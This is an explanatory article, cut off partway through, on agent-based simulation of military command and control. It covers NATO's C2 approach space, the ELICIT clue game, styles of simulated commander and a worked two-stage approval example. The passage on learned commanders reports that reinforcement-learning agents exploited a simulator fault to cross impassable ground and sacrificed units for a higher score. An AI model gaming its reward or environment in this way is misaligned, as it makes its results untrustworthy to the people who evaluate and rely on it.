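# Agent-based models of military command and control: calibration, validation and the limits of simulated commanders

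## What command and control is, and why it is simulated

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority over military forces. A commander sets the forces' goals and adjusts their activity as events unfold. An agent-based model of C2 is a computer simulation of the people and machines involved. Each simulated officer, staff section or sensor receives messages and acts according to its own rules, and the organisation's performance arises from these many small steps. Analysts have used such models since the late 1990s to compare ways of commanding without fighting a war. Armed forces are now buying artificial intelligence (AI) for headquarters work, so the models can also be used to help decide how much authority the new software should have.

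### Command, control and decision rights

Conley, Freeman and colleagues, in *C2 by Design*, describe command and control (C2) as the means by which a commander recognises what needs doing and sees that it happens. Official definitions are more formal and differ somewhat from one another. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* defines C2 as the authority and direction that a designated commander exercises over forces to accomplish a mission. US joint doctrine, quoted in Air University's *Command and Control Terms of Reference*, defines command as the lawful authority to assign missions to subordinates, and control as the managing and directing of forces. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, cite Australian doctrine, in which command includes responsibility, accountability and leadership as well as authority and decision-making,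 while control is a narrower authority over part of what subordinate organisations do.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) gives the most convenient definition for modelling. Command sets the intent and the starting conditions, and control adjusts those conditions as the situation changes. The definition does not specify who or what performs each function, so an analyst can describe a machine taking over a task without first deciding whether doctrine allows it.

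Suppose a reconnaissance team sees a rocket launcher parked under trees near a village and asks for an air strike. The request goes to brigade headquarters, where an officer checks the position, asks whether friendly troops are close by and judges whether the launcher is worth sending an aircraft for. If the brigade approves, the request goes up to division headquarters, which controls the aircraft. Another officer there weighs it against competing requests and the risk to the villagers, then approves or refuses it. This takes time, during which the launcher can drive away.

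Most of the command in this story happened the day before, when the divisional commander made rocket launchers the priority and set a limit on the civilian harm the division would accept. Control is what the two headquarters do once the message arrives, including calling the aircraft back if a school bus appears on the road.

A decision right is an entitlement to make a particular decision. The strike request involves several: whether to forward the request, whether to approve the strike, which aircraft to send, and whether to call it off. Delegation means giving one of these rights to a subordinate or to a machine. The divisional commander could let the brigade approve strikes on launchers outside built-up areas. Fewer launchers would escape while the brigade waited for approval, but division would no longer check the brigade's decisions, and the brigade may not know that another unit has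 just moved into the wood. Whether delegation is worthwhile here depends on how long launchers stay put, how often the brigade misjudges a target, and how many requests are already waiting at division.

NATO's *C2 Agility* traces the problem to the late eighteenth century, when longer-ranged and more accurate weapons forced armies to spread out and gave an advantage to those that could delegate. Napoleon shared his vision with his corps commanders and gave them latitude. In Prussia, a school of "leading by task" developed despite resistance from officers who preferred to lead by orders. Delegation worked only where superiors and subordinates understood the situation in the same way. Before modern communications, that shared understanding had to come from doctrine, training and experienced soldiers.

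Mission command descends from the Prussian idea. A leader states the intent, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and trusts subordinates to choose the means. Hepworth and colleagues note that the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all profess it, and that NATO has made it the alliance's philosophy of command, but that practice differs considerably among them. An analyst therefore learns little from the label, and a model of any of these armies has to specify who may actually make each decision.

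### The C2 approach space

Decision rights alone do not describe an organisation. Two divisions could both let their brigades approve strikes and still work very differently, because in one of them the brigade can see where every friendly unit is and in the other it cannot. A C2 approach is a way of organising command that takes in these differences, and the usual description has three dimensions, which a US working group introduced in 2004 and NATO researchers then adopted:

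- **Allocation of decision rights**: who may decide what. In the strike case, whether approval rests with the brigade, the division or both.
- **Patterns of interaction**: who talks to whom. The reconnaissance team might be able to speak only to its brigade, or also to the division and to the pilot.
- **Distribution of information**: who knows what. The officer at brigade might see only the request, or might also see the division's map and its queue of other targets.

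Together the dimensions form the C2 approach space. An approach is a region in this space, since officers can carry out the same arrangement in slightly different ways. In practice the dimensions affect one another, though an organisation could in principle set each one separately. The NATO group warns that an organisation can behave dysfunctionally if it sets its communication channels and information policy without considering who has the right to make decisions. For example, a brigade might have the right to strike but no information about neighbouring units.

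NATO distinguishes five types of approach to command and control, which describe how several organisations work together, such as the national contingents of a coalition, or an army and the aid agencies around it. "Decision rights" here therefore means the rights that each participant gives up to the group. Suppose that the brigade belongs to one ally and the division with its aircraft to another.

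| Type | What the organisations share | What becomes of the strike request |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | Nothing: no common aim, no contact, no rights given up | The division never hears of the launcher |
| De-Conflicted | Boundaries and limits that keep them out of each other's way | The brigade uses its own weapons on its own side of a line and leaves the other side alone |
| Coordinated | Some common intent, linked plans, periodic contact | The brigade applies for aircraft that the division set aside for it in the plan |
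| Collaborative | A single plan, near-continuous contact, some pooling of resources | Both staffs work from one target list and settle priorities jointly |
| Edge | All relevant information, with decision rights that shift as circumstances require | The unit with the best picture and an aircraft in reach makes the decision |

The NATO group considers the Edge region often desirable but not always the best arrangement in the table, because different missions call for different approaches. It adds that an organisation must be able to notice when its approach no longer fits and change it. De-Conflicted C2 needs few resources and is adequate where the task divides cleanly by area or function. Edge C2 requires good networks, wide access to information and partners willing to share it.

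An earlier NATO group had placed the five types along a diagonal of the space because it reasoned that a move along one dimension needs matching moves along the other two. The later group disagreed, finding that approaches off the diagonal have merit in some circumstances and noting that some organisations can move along only one or two dimensions in the near term. A headquarters makes such a move when it buys better software but keeps its old approval rules.

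### Equations, wargames and agents

The oldest mathematical models of combat have no headquarters in them. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester published the classic example in 1916. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers on two sides, let α be the rate at which one soldier of side A puts enemies out of action, and let β be the same rate for side B. If everyone can fire at everyone, then

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA.

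Each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other. The two equations imply that αA² − βB² stays constant throughout the battle, so a side's strength grows with the square of its numbers. If 1,000 soldiers meet 800 of equal quality and both sides fight to the end, the larger side wins with 600 survivors, because 1,000² − 800² = 600². This calculation takes one line, but it doesn't represent the strike request. An analyst who believes that a slow headquarters weakens side A can lower α, but has to decide by how much, even though the model was supposed to provide that estimate.

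*Agent-Based Modeling for Testing and Designing Novel Decentralized Command and Control* (Bonabeau, Hunt and Gaudiano, 2003) defines an agent-based model as a collection of autonomous decision-making entities, each of which assesses its own situation and decides by a set of rules. The paper recommends such models where individuals follow thresholds and if-then rules, where they remember and learn, where it matters who is connected to whom, and where averages mislead because small fluctuations can grow. The strike request meets all these conditions. An officer approves a strike only above some level of confidence, and is more careful after approving a bad one. The request travels along particular links, and a single long delay at division can hold up everything behind it.

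Their clearest illustration is a party game. Ten to forty people in a room each secretly pick two others, A and B, and move so as to keep A between themselves and B. The group mills around the room. If everyone instead tries to stand between A and B, the group collapses almost at once into a tight knot. This difference is hard to guess from the two rules, but a simulation of the game reproduces it. They also report a model of 200 people fleeing through a single exit, in which 44 got out within 45 seconds. With a pillar just in front of the exit, slightly off centre, 72 got out.

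Bonabeau and Gaudiano worked for Icosystem, a company that built such models, and they and their co-author present these surprises as a reason to use the models. But the party game also suggests that a small error in an officer's rule may make the model of the whole organisation badly wrong, since a small change in the game's rules can turn a scattered crowd into a tight cluster.

In a wargame, people play the commanders, and umpires or a computer work out the results of their decisions. The players bring human judgement, including its inventiveness and mistakes, and no one has to write down the commanders' rules in advance. But a wargame can't be repeated exactly. Officers who play a second time remember the first, and bringing in other officers changes the people along with whatever else the organisers meant to change. An agent-based model can run the same morning a thousand times and change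 only the brigade's right to approve. But it replaces the officer with a simulated commander, the part of the model that makes the decisions a human commander would otherwise make.

A program that simulates command and control needs a good deal of work after it is written before its results can be believed. Verification means checking that the program does what its designers specified, for instance that a request the brigade refuses never reaches the division. Calibration means choosing parameter values, such as the minutes an officer needs to read a request, so that the model's output matches data. Validation means judging whether the model represents the world well enough for a stated use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model may be used for a stated purpose.

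### Why analysts simulate command

The first reason to simulate command and control is that there are few wars to study. For *C2 Agility*, the NATO group examined eight historical cases: the Rwandan genocide, cyber attacks on Estonia and Georgia, earthquakes at Lake Garda and in Haiti, the Olympic Games in Munich and Vancouver, and the campaign in Helmand province in Afghanistan. Only Helmand is a NATO combat campaign. The group supplemented these cases with experiments on four simulation platforms, including ELICIT, a laboratory game in which a team pools clues to identify a planned attack.

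Past wars may also be a poor guide to future ones. Galey (2026), in *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment*, observes that US forces have spent three decades in largely permissive environments, while their likely opponents now organise specifically to disrupt communications and decision-making. Records of approvals given over working radio links are poor evidence of how a division would operate if it lost those links for six hours.

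Experiments with officers could fill some of the gaps in the historical evidence, but staffing two headquarters takes dozens of trained people away from their posts for days and yields only a handful of strike decisions under one or two approaches. Comparing five approaches under varying workloads, with enough repetitions to separate the effect of the approach from luck, would require more officers than the armed forces will release.

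Some organisations do not exist yet. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which has no past operations to examine. Two months later, an internal memo was still setting deadlines to define it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Bonabeau and colleagues argued in 2003 that commanders will not adopt decentralised arrangements in general until they have reliable tools for testing them, including against rare but possible breakdowns. This is a sound explanation of why people want simulations, but when an organisation has no record, the modeller also has little to check the simulation against.

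### AI agents in the headquarters

The question of delegation now extends to software. An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal without step-by-step instructions, choosing which sources to consult and which tools to use. MeriTalk reported that the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) unveiled a programme called Agent Network on June 25, 2026. The department's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the work with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. The suppliers include Palantir, whose software underpins the Maven targeting system already in use, and a newer firm, Lumbra. Military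 AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed the lead office in November and said that existing programmes would continue.

The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In terms of the approach space, this amounts to a claim that the programme changes the distribution of information but not the allocation of decision rights. Richard and colleagues, who open their paper with Agent Network, argue that agents shift all three dimensions at once, often without anyone deciding that they should. An agent that chooses which sources to query determines what information the commander can reason with, and they consider that choice a decision right. Agents that pass tasks to one another replace conversations between staff officers. An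 incoming watch officer receives background that the officer did not help assemble, drawn from an agent's memory. Richard and colleagues infer these effects from how such systems work, without measurements from a real headquarters.

The strike request shows why the inference is plausible. If an agent ranks the requests before the divisional officer reads them, the officer is still the only one who approves strikes. But when forty requests come in and the officer has time to read ten, the ranking determines which thirty go unread.

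Oversight may not catch up quickly. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents, and that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

The department promises to test Agent Network rigorously during development and fielding. Even thorough tests of the software alone would not show how a brigade and a division perform once it ranks their requests, or once a commander lets it approve some of them. An agent-based model can estimate the effect, such as how many more launchers and how many more wrong targets would be hit. But the estimate comes from simulated commanders whose rules somebody had to write, or whose role a language model now plays. The practical question is when such an estimate is good enough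 to justify letting the software make the decision.

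## How the models are built: organisations, information flow and decision rules

An agent-based model of a headquarters needs a network that defines who may contact whom, queues where messages wait, and delays for the time officers spend on them. Each agent needs its own picture of the situation and a rule for acting on it. The agents also need an environment, which may be a battlefield or only a stock of documents, and the analyst needs a measure of merit to score the organisation at the end of a run. The modeller must choose all of these, and choices that seem minor can determine the result.

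The clue-pooling game ELICIT is small enough to show how the parts fit together.

### The ELICIT task

The US Defense Department's Command and Control Research Program created ELICIT for experiments with people. Smart, Richardson and colleagues describe the usual game in *Towards a Cognitively Realistic Computational Model of Team Problem Solving*. Seventeen players at networked computers try to work out who will carry out a terrorist attack, against what kind of target, in which country and at what time. They receive 68 one-sentence clues in three waves, four per player in total, and nobody can solve the puzzle with only four. A player can send a clue to a colleague or post it on one of four shared pages, called websites, where others with access to that page can fetch it. Players submit an identification when they think the answer is clear, and may answer all four questions or only some.

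Players reason mostly by elimination. One clue states that the Gray and Teal groups do not employ suicide bombers, and another that a suicide bomber will attack a school. A player needs both clues to rule out Gray and Teal. Many clues are noise, such as the remark that the Rose group may be involved. *N2C2M2 Validation using abELICIT* (Manso, 2012) used a set with 33 relevant clues and 35 that were noise. A few clues are ambiguous. The designers meant "Sigma has closed all its schools" to rule out the country Sigma as the site of the attack, but Smart and colleagues note that a player need not read it that way.

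The clues in ELICIT are always true, and together they are enough to solve the problem. Smart and colleagues point out that intelligence analysts have no such assurance and must deal with reports that conflict or go out of date. ELICIT is therefore better suited to studying how an organisation moves information than how well it judges that information.

In abELICIT, software agents replace the human players. Manso used them partly to save time and money, and partly because human players behaved unpredictably, which made it hard to keep an organisation in one region of the C2 approach space. According to the International C2 Institute's *Experimental Laboratory for Investigating Collaboration, Information-sharing, and Trust*, members of the ELICIT user community get the software and the accumulated data free if they run baseline games for a hierarchy and an Edge organisation and share their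 results.

### Who may contact whom

abELICIT stores an organisation as a table in a text file, with a row of ones and zeros for each player. A one in column 5 lets the player send clues to player 5, and four further columns control access to the websites. Manso wrote one such file for each of NATO's five C2 approaches. The Coordinated file describes a hierarchy in which player 1 is the coordinator, players 2 to 5 lead teams that work on who, what, where and when, and players 6 to 17 are the team members, three to a team. The three rows below show the pattern, with the digits grouped for the coordinator, the four leaders, and then the members of the Who, What, Where and When teams.

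| Player | Hierarchy: players 1–17 | Websites | Edge: players 1–17 | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, coordinator | 0 1111 000 000 000 000 | 1111 | 0 1111 111 111 111 111 | 1111 |
| 2, Who leader | 1 0000 111 000 000 000 | 1000 | 1 0111 111 111 111 111 | 1111 |
| 6, Who member | 0 1000 011 000 000 000 | 1000 | 1 1111 011 111 111 111 | 1111 |

The hierarchy connects 28 of the 136 possible pairs of players, and the Edge organisation connects all of them. If a member of the When team holds a clue that a member of the Who team needs, in the hierarchy it has to pass through the When leader, the coordinator and the Who leader, while in the Edge organisation it can go directly from one member to the other.

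Very small changes to the contact table can have large effects. Manso's tables for De-Conflicted and Coordinated C2 differ in four cells, which control the coordinator's access to the websites. The coordinator finished with 20 clues when those cells held zeros and all 68 when they held ones. A total of 20 would result if the coordinator held four clues from the game and received four more from each team leader. The agents seem to have passed on the clues the game dealt them but not those they received from colleagues. Staff officers routinely relay other people's reports. Without such relaying, the hierarchy carried much less traffic up and down than its contact table allowed.

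The tables for Collaborative and Edge C2 have the same ones and zeros, and Manso separated the two approaches by how teams are scored. A Collaborative team succeeds if the coordinator gets all four answers right, or if every team leader answers their own question correctly. An Edge team succeeds if, for each question, the players' most common answer is right. In the Coordinated hierarchy, only the coordinator's answer counts.

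A decision right in these runs is thus mainly a rule about whose answer counts, which the researcher applies after the run. Real decision rights can also change how people work. A brigade officer who knows that division will check a strike request may read it less carefully than one whose approval is final, but an agent in abELICIT works the same way whether or not its answer will count. Ockerman (2012) describes ELICIT Multistrike, a variant for human players that makes the decision right part of the game. There are two groups of three analysts, each group watches one country, and a single commander has sole authority to call a strike in either country.

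### One clue's way through an agent

The abELICIT agent has about fifty adjustable parameters. *Command & Control in Virtual Environments*, by Wynn, Ruddy and Nissen, lists the full settings of a sample agent that shares clues only with players 2 to 5, the four team leaders. If this agent received the clue about the suicide bomber, it could share it only with those four players.

The clue first joins a queue of unlimited length, from which the agent takes the newest message first. Selecting and screening the clue take one second each. Some agents would pass the clue on before processing it, but this one processes it first, which takes three seconds. Each processed clue has a value, and when the values of the new clues add up to a threshold, here 2, the agent spends another three seconds updating its awareness, the tables that hold its current view of who, what, where and when. It then spends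 four seconds deciding whether to share the clue and with whom, a step the designers call social processing. This agent has a low propensity to share, so it sends the clue only to the recipients on its fixed list, which takes eight seconds per recipient.

If the clue triggers an update, these delays total 12 seconds before the agent starts sharing the clue and 44 seconds before the fourth leader has it. Unlike the software agents, a human player can send a clue to several people in one action.

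The agent can also fetch clues from a website, which takes nine seconds each time and can happen at most once every 90 seconds. It attempts an answer only after 42 minutes, and only if it has taken at least 20 messages from its queue and has some information on at least three of the four questions. It leaves blank any question on which its confidence is below 0.5. Wynn and colleagues took settings of this kind from the logs and questionnaires of human players.

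Even simple rules like these can interact badly. In the version that Wynn and colleagues used, an agent checked whether it was time to answer only while it was processing new information. If its last clue arrived before the 42-minute mark, it never answered, however much information it had in its tables. The developers changed the code in the next version. Reading the settings alone would not have revealed the fault, because each setting was reasonable.

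Delays matter most when messages pile up. Manso's workload figure, which counts the shared clues that agents have to process, was 32 in the Coordinated hierarchy and 320 in the open Collaborative and Edge organisations. Manso modelled slow, average and fast agents. In those two open organisations, the slow agents stopped fetching clues from the websites because they never finished processing what colleagues had sent.

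An agent's picture of the situation can be incomplete or wrong, so the program has to store it separately from the true situation. Moffat (2011), in *Adapting Modeling & Simulation for Network Enabled Operations*, illustrates this with WISE, a wargame and simulation system of the UK defence laboratory. WISE can show where both sides' forces really are, where Blue thinks they are and where Red thinks they are. Moffat also borrows three levels of situational awareness from psychology: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For the rocket launcher under the trees, the levels would be receiving the report, realising that the launcher is about to fire, and expecting it to drive off within ten minutes. The abELICIT agent's tables cover the first two levels for one fixed puzzle, and the third is unnecessary because nothing in the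 puzzle moves.

### The environment and the measure of merit

The environment in ELICIT is the set of clues. Manso acknowledges that it has no vehicles, bridges or weapons, and that no decision changes anything outside the team, so a wrong answer causes no casualties and does not alert an enemy.

*An Agent-based Simulation of Military Headquarters* (Sweeney, 2009) describes an Australian model of headquarters work with one agent for each member of staff. It runs for weeks or months of simulated time, during which incidents and requests come in from outside. The model represents staff skills, information sources and documents as lists of named topics, such as air transport or armoured combat, each with a depth from 1 to 10. Agents combine their skills with the sources to build documents, and the program scores the work by comparing it with a hidden goal list attached to the situation. If the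 goal list has air transport at 7 and the staff's plan has reached 3, the staff still have work to do. The goal list can change as the situation changes. Hundreds of agents can interact this way with a tolerable amount of computation. But the score measures only how thoroughly a plan treats each topic, so a thorough plan that sends aircraft to the wrong airfield would still get full marks.

The measure of merit can also reverse a ranking. Manso counted how many correct answers the 17 players gave to the four questions, out of a possible 68. The Coordinated hierarchy averaged about 10 and the Collaborative organisation about 62. They scored 0.97 and 0.99 on effectiveness, though these scores are not strictly comparable because each approach has its own criterion for success. Nearly everyone in the hierarchy lacked the answers, but it still succeeded because it delivered all the clues to the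 one player whose answer counted. The hierarchy came first on effectiveness per unit of effort, with 0.29 against 0.13 for the Collaborative organisation and 0.12 for Edge. Manso had not expected this and notes that it holds only where one person can take in all the information in the time available. An analyst who wanted to know which organisation would survive the loss of its coordinator would use the number of correct answers instead.

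### Ways of writing a commander

The agents in ELICIT only have to work out the facts, but a simulated commander also has to decide how to act on them. Modellers have written such commanders in several quite different ways.

The simplest simulated commanders are sets of weights. In the late 1990s Andrew Ilachinski at the US Center for Naval Analyses built ISAAC and its successor EINSTein, and defence researchers in New Zealand built MANA along similar lines. Agents in these models move on a grid. For each square it could move to, an agent multiplies the distances to friends, enemies and objectives by their weights and adds the results, then moves to the square with the best total. If the lowest score is best, for example, the score might be twice the distance to the objective minus the distance to the nearest enemy. A square 5 steps from the objective and 2 from the enemy scores 8. A square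 6 steps from the objective and 5 from the enemy scores 7, so the agent takes the longer way round. If the modeller halves the weight on the enemy, the scores become 9 and 9.5, and the agent takes the more direct route. The method is fast and produces lifelike flocking and flanking, but an agent that follows weights alone has no plan and no representation of its superior's intent, and an order can affect it only by changing its weights.

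Kewley's *Agent-Based Model of Auftragstaktik* (2004) applied weights to mission command (Auftragstaktik in German). In its simulation, JCombat, a tank-heavy company team crosses a valley to attack dispersed and well-hidden defenders. An order specifies a type of movement and a destination rather than a route. Each type of movement has its own weights. An assault favours speed and destroying the enemy, while reconnaissance favours finding the enemy. A search program looks for the route with the best weighted score and searches again as new reports come in. Units may also decide to shift their final positions by up to 2,000 or 3,000 metres.

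Kewley compared three ways of choosing routes: units followed fixed routes, platoons chose their own, or platoons and individual vehicles both chose. Each arrangement ran 20 times with a force like the US Army's at the time and 20 times with one modelled on its planned Future Combat System, which had better sensors and precision fire but less armour. The table gives average losses.

| Who chooses | Friendly losses, current force | Friendly losses, future force | Enemy losses, current force | Enemy losses, future force |
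|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (fixed routes) | 21.5 | 14.1 | 27.7 | 46.0 |
| Platoons | 19.8 | 15.0 | 33.9 | 56.3 |
| Platoons and vehicles | 19.5 | 12.3 | 41.1 | 84.9 |

Friendly losses did not change significantly. Enemy losses rose with freedom of action, and much more steeply for the future force. Kewley concluded that better-informed forces gain more from mission command, and presented the runs as objective evidence for a German general's claim that only Auftragstaktik can exploit sophisticated technology. The design does not support so strong a conclusion, because it compares local adaptation with no adaptation at all. The centralised force cannot respond to anything once the attack has begun, whereas a real central headquarters would send new orders, though late and perhaps garbled. Kewley also warns that the combat data were unofficial, that no US Army authority had accredited JCombat,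 and that the purpose was to test whether a simulation could represent command, not to compare the two forces rigorously.

Moffat separates deliberate planning, which sets out missions from the top down before the action starts, from rapid planning, which individual commanders do in reaction to events. Moffat compares deliberate planning to feed-forward control, in which a controller acts on a forecast. Rapid planning resembles feedback control, in which a controller acts on the error it observes, as a thermostat does. The mixture depends on the C2 approach. A De-Conflicted force relies mostly on the deliberate plan, while a force near the Edge region relies on a broad intent and a great deal of rapid planning. An analyst can therefore change the approach without rewriting the simulated commanders, which Kewley's fixed routes did not allow.

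This scheme does not by itself cover bargaining between commanders of equal rank. When officers playing WISE tried an experimental, less hierarchical arrangement, they lent one another assets and tended to keep nothing in reserve, because each counted on the others for help. Moffat suspects they did this partly because they were taking risks to win a game. To make simulated commanders behave this way, a modeller would have to write rules for trust and lending as well as for planning.

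Recognition-primed decision-making is one way to model rapid decisions. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the idea in the 1980s from interviews with fire commanders. They found that experienced commanders rarely compare options. Instead, they recognise a situation as a familiar type, recall what usually works, imagine carrying it out and act if they foresee no problem. A program can represent this with a library of typical situations, each with its cues and standard response, and a test that the response must pass. The simulated commander decides quickly and accepts the first adequate option, as people under pressure do. The model is weakest in unfamiliar situations, where a real officer will improvise or ask for help but the program follows whatever rule its programmer wrote for the case of no match.

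A belief-desire-intention agent represents separately what it believes, what it wants and the plan it has committed to. Das (2019), in *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents*, uses this scheme for the commander of an air-defence squadron. New radar data change the agent's beliefs and trigger events, and each event retrieves the plans that could respond to it. The agent discards plans that do not fit its beliefs and carries out the highest-ranked one left. For incoming aircraft, a plan's rank is the level of threat, which the agent calculates from range, speed, altitude, angle of attack, type of target and apparent intent. The threat rules use fuzzy logic, so a range can be partly "close" and partly "medium". A full set would have 1,215 rules, so Das writes a small number, including the two extremes, and the program interpolates the rest. A separate optimisation then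 assigns weapons to targets.

With this design, an analyst can trace every choice back to a belief and a rule. But the radar agent receives the hardest judgement, what an approaching aircraft intends, as an input. It also takes a figure from the user, between 0 for peace and 1 for full-scale war. Das tested whether the agent ever pursued conflicting goals, and in 500 runs it never did. That test does not show whether the agent ranks threats in a way that air-defence officers would accept.

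Cognitive architectures start from a general model of the mind rather than from a particular task. ACT-R, which psychologists have used to model tasks ranging from memory tests to driving, divides thinking among modules for functions such as vision, memory and goals. Each module passes information through a buffer that can hold one item, and a central set of if-then rules responds to the buffers' contents. Smart and colleagues wrote 124 such rules for the ELICIT puzzle. One of them rules out the group the agent is considering if that group does not use suicide bombers and the agent recalls that the attack will be a suicide bombing. Because memory in ACT-R fades at an adjustable rate, analysts can study how individual forgetting affects a team, which they cannot do with abELICIT's delays and thresholds.

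At the time of that paper, the model's agents could work out an answer from the clues but could not yet decide when to share a clue or with whom, which is the main focus of ELICIT. The programmers also had to translate each sentence of the clues by hand into statements that the rules could use, and a new set of clues would need a new translation.

Commanders of the last type learn their rules. In reinforcement learning, a program plays a scenario many thousands of times and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021), in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, trained commanders this way for a brigade attack across a dry riverbed, using an adapted version of the video game StarCraft II and a military simulator called OpSim. In OpSim the commander gained a point for each enemy unit destroyed and lost a point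 for each friendly unit destroyed, with half-points for damage and a small penalty for distance from the objective. After 212,000 simulated battles, which took 44 hours, the learned commander lost 0.4 units and destroyed 8.4 enemy units on average, while a commander following rules written by military experts lost about 4 and destroyed 5.4. The learned commander fought only with its most lethal units, the companies equipped with Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles, and kept its vulnerable units away from the enemy.

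Learning is attractive because nobody had to write that tactic down. But a learned commander fits the simulator, including its mistakes. In an early experiment, the program exploited a fault that let armoured vehicles cross impassable ground. Goecks and colleagues also report that their learned commanders will sacrifice units for a higher final score, which a human commander might refuse to do. They leave open whether learned tactics need to resemble human ones. The tactics may not need to in a tool that advises a commander, but they must in a model meant to predict how a human-led brigade would perform. Language models can now play the commander too, and they raise a similar issue.

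### Adding a machine to the organisation

Modellers usually represent an autonomous system in these models as another agent, with shorter delays than a human officer, a different error rate and its own decision rights. In abELICIT, a program that sorts incoming reports would have a row in the contact table and a processing delay of perhaps a tenth of a second instead of three seconds. If it were also allowed to decide, its answer would count in the scoring.

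The error rate is harder to model. None of the settings published by Manso or by Wynn and colleagues makes an agent misread a clue. Agents fail because they lack information or run out of time, whereas human players sometimes failed even when they had all the relevant clues. An analyst who used abELICIT unchanged to compare a human with a machine would therefore be comparing only their speed.

A fast machine that forwards ten times as many reports fills the queues of the slower agents that receive them, as happened to the slow agents in Manso's open organisations. The modeller therefore cannot work out the machine's benefit from its own delays alone, because the benefit also depends on whom it may contact and how those recipients choose what to read first.

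The simulated commander is sometimes a program that could itself be used in the field. Das describes software that runs a whole air-defence system without human intervention, and an armed force could in principle install it. A simulation can therefore use the software's exact decision rule, but it must still approximate the radar returns, the enemy and any people around the software. Kewley's vehicle agents stand for human vehicle commanders, but they only try positions at random and move to the one with the best score, which an uncrewed vehicle could also do. The simulation does not distinguish between giving freedom of action to a sergeant and giving it to a robot, so the rise in enemy losses is not evidence for choosing one over the other.

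A single error rate also doesn't show how errors cluster. Suppose officers and a program each misjudge one strike request in twenty, and 40 requests arrive each morning. If the officers' mistakes are independent, division can expect about two bad decisions on a typical morning. If the program fails only against a particular kind of camouflage, and the enemy uses that camouflage everywhere on one morning in twenty, the program makes 40 mistakes that morning and none on the other nineteen. Because the averages are equal, a model that draws each error separately would treat the officers and the program as interchangeable, even though the difference would matter to a commander.

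### The two-stage approval example

All of these models are too large to check by hand. The following example is small enough to solve exactly, and it keeps the central problem of the strike request, which is whether the decision comes before the target leaves.

A request passes through two stages. In the relay stage, which takes 8 minutes on average, a headquarters receives the request, checks it and passes it to the officer authorised to decide. In the deliberation stage, which takes 2 minutes on average, that officer decides. The target stays exposed for an average of 10 minutes from the start of the request. All three times are independent and exponentially distributed, so the chance that a time with mean m lasts longer than t minutes is e^(−t/m). The measure of merit is the share of requests that the officer decides while the target is still exposed. It does not measure whether the decisions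 are right.

Consider the relay stage as a race. In any short interval the relay finishes at a rate of 1/8 per minute, and the target leaves at a rate of 1/10 per minute. The chance that the relay finishes first is its share of the combined rate:

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/10) = 10/(10 + 8) = 0.556.

If the target is still there, a second race begins between the deliberation and the target's departure. Exponential times have no memory, so a target that has already stayed for eight minutes will stay another ten on average, just like a fresh one. The chance that the deliberation wins is therefore 10/(10 + 2) = 0.833. The officer decides in time only if both stages win their races, so

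P(in time) = 10/(10 + 8) × 10/(10 + 2) = 0.463.

The chance that a request gets through before the target leaves depends on the shape of the distributions as well as their averages. The two stages together take 10 minutes on average, the same as the target's average stay. If the stages took exactly 8 and 2 minutes every time, the chance would be e^(−1), or 0.368. Variable delays with the same mean give a higher chance here, because unusually fast requests raise it more than unusually slow ones lower it.

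An agent-based version has three agents: a target, a relay officer and a deciding officer. At the start of each run, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each of the three times and converts it with the formula −m × ln(U), where m is the mean for that time. If the numbers are 0.60 for the relay, 0.30 for the deliberation and 0.45 for the target, the relay takes 4.1 minutes, the deliberation takes 2.4 and the target stays for 8.0. The decision comes after 6.5 minutes, before the target leaves. The program repeats this with new random numbers and counts the successes. The share of successes over 10,000 runs should be within about 0.01 of the calculated 0.463 in 95% of cases. A share of 0.50 would almost certainly mean a programming error, so comparing the simulated share with the calculated one helps verify the code.

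The agent-based model becomes useful when the officers have more than one request to handle. Suppose two requests arrive together, for two targets that appear at the same moment. Each officer handles one request at a time, in order, and finishes it even if its target has gone. The first request still has a 0.463 chance of success. The second has a chance of only 0.244 because it has to wait for the relay officer, and sometimes for the deciding officer as well. Both chances can still be calculated by hand. With forty requests, and officers who drop stale requests or take the most urgent first, the algebra soon becomes unmanageable, while the agent-based model needs only a few more rules.

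## Calibration: where the parameter values come from

The two-stage approval example assumes that the relay takes 8 minutes on average and the decision takes 2. An analyst modelling a real division needs many such values. For example, a team of 17 abELICIT agents has around 800 settings. Ideally the analyst would calibrate them all against data, but in models of command many values come from a field manual, an officer's estimate or the modeller's imagination, because nobody has recorded the data.

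### Sources of parameter values

The table shows what five kinds of source might offer an analyst who needs the relay time.

| Source | What the analyst might find | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Requests go from brigade to division | Who should contact whom, but not how long it takes |
| Expert judgement | Former brigade officers estimate 5 to 15 minutes | A plausible range |
| Exercise logs | Times for several hundred requests | Values for similar units in similar conditions |
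| Laboratory logs | Students pass on a clue after two minutes | Comparisons between laboratory teams |
| A guess | The analyst picks 8 minutes | Statements about what would follow if 8 were right |

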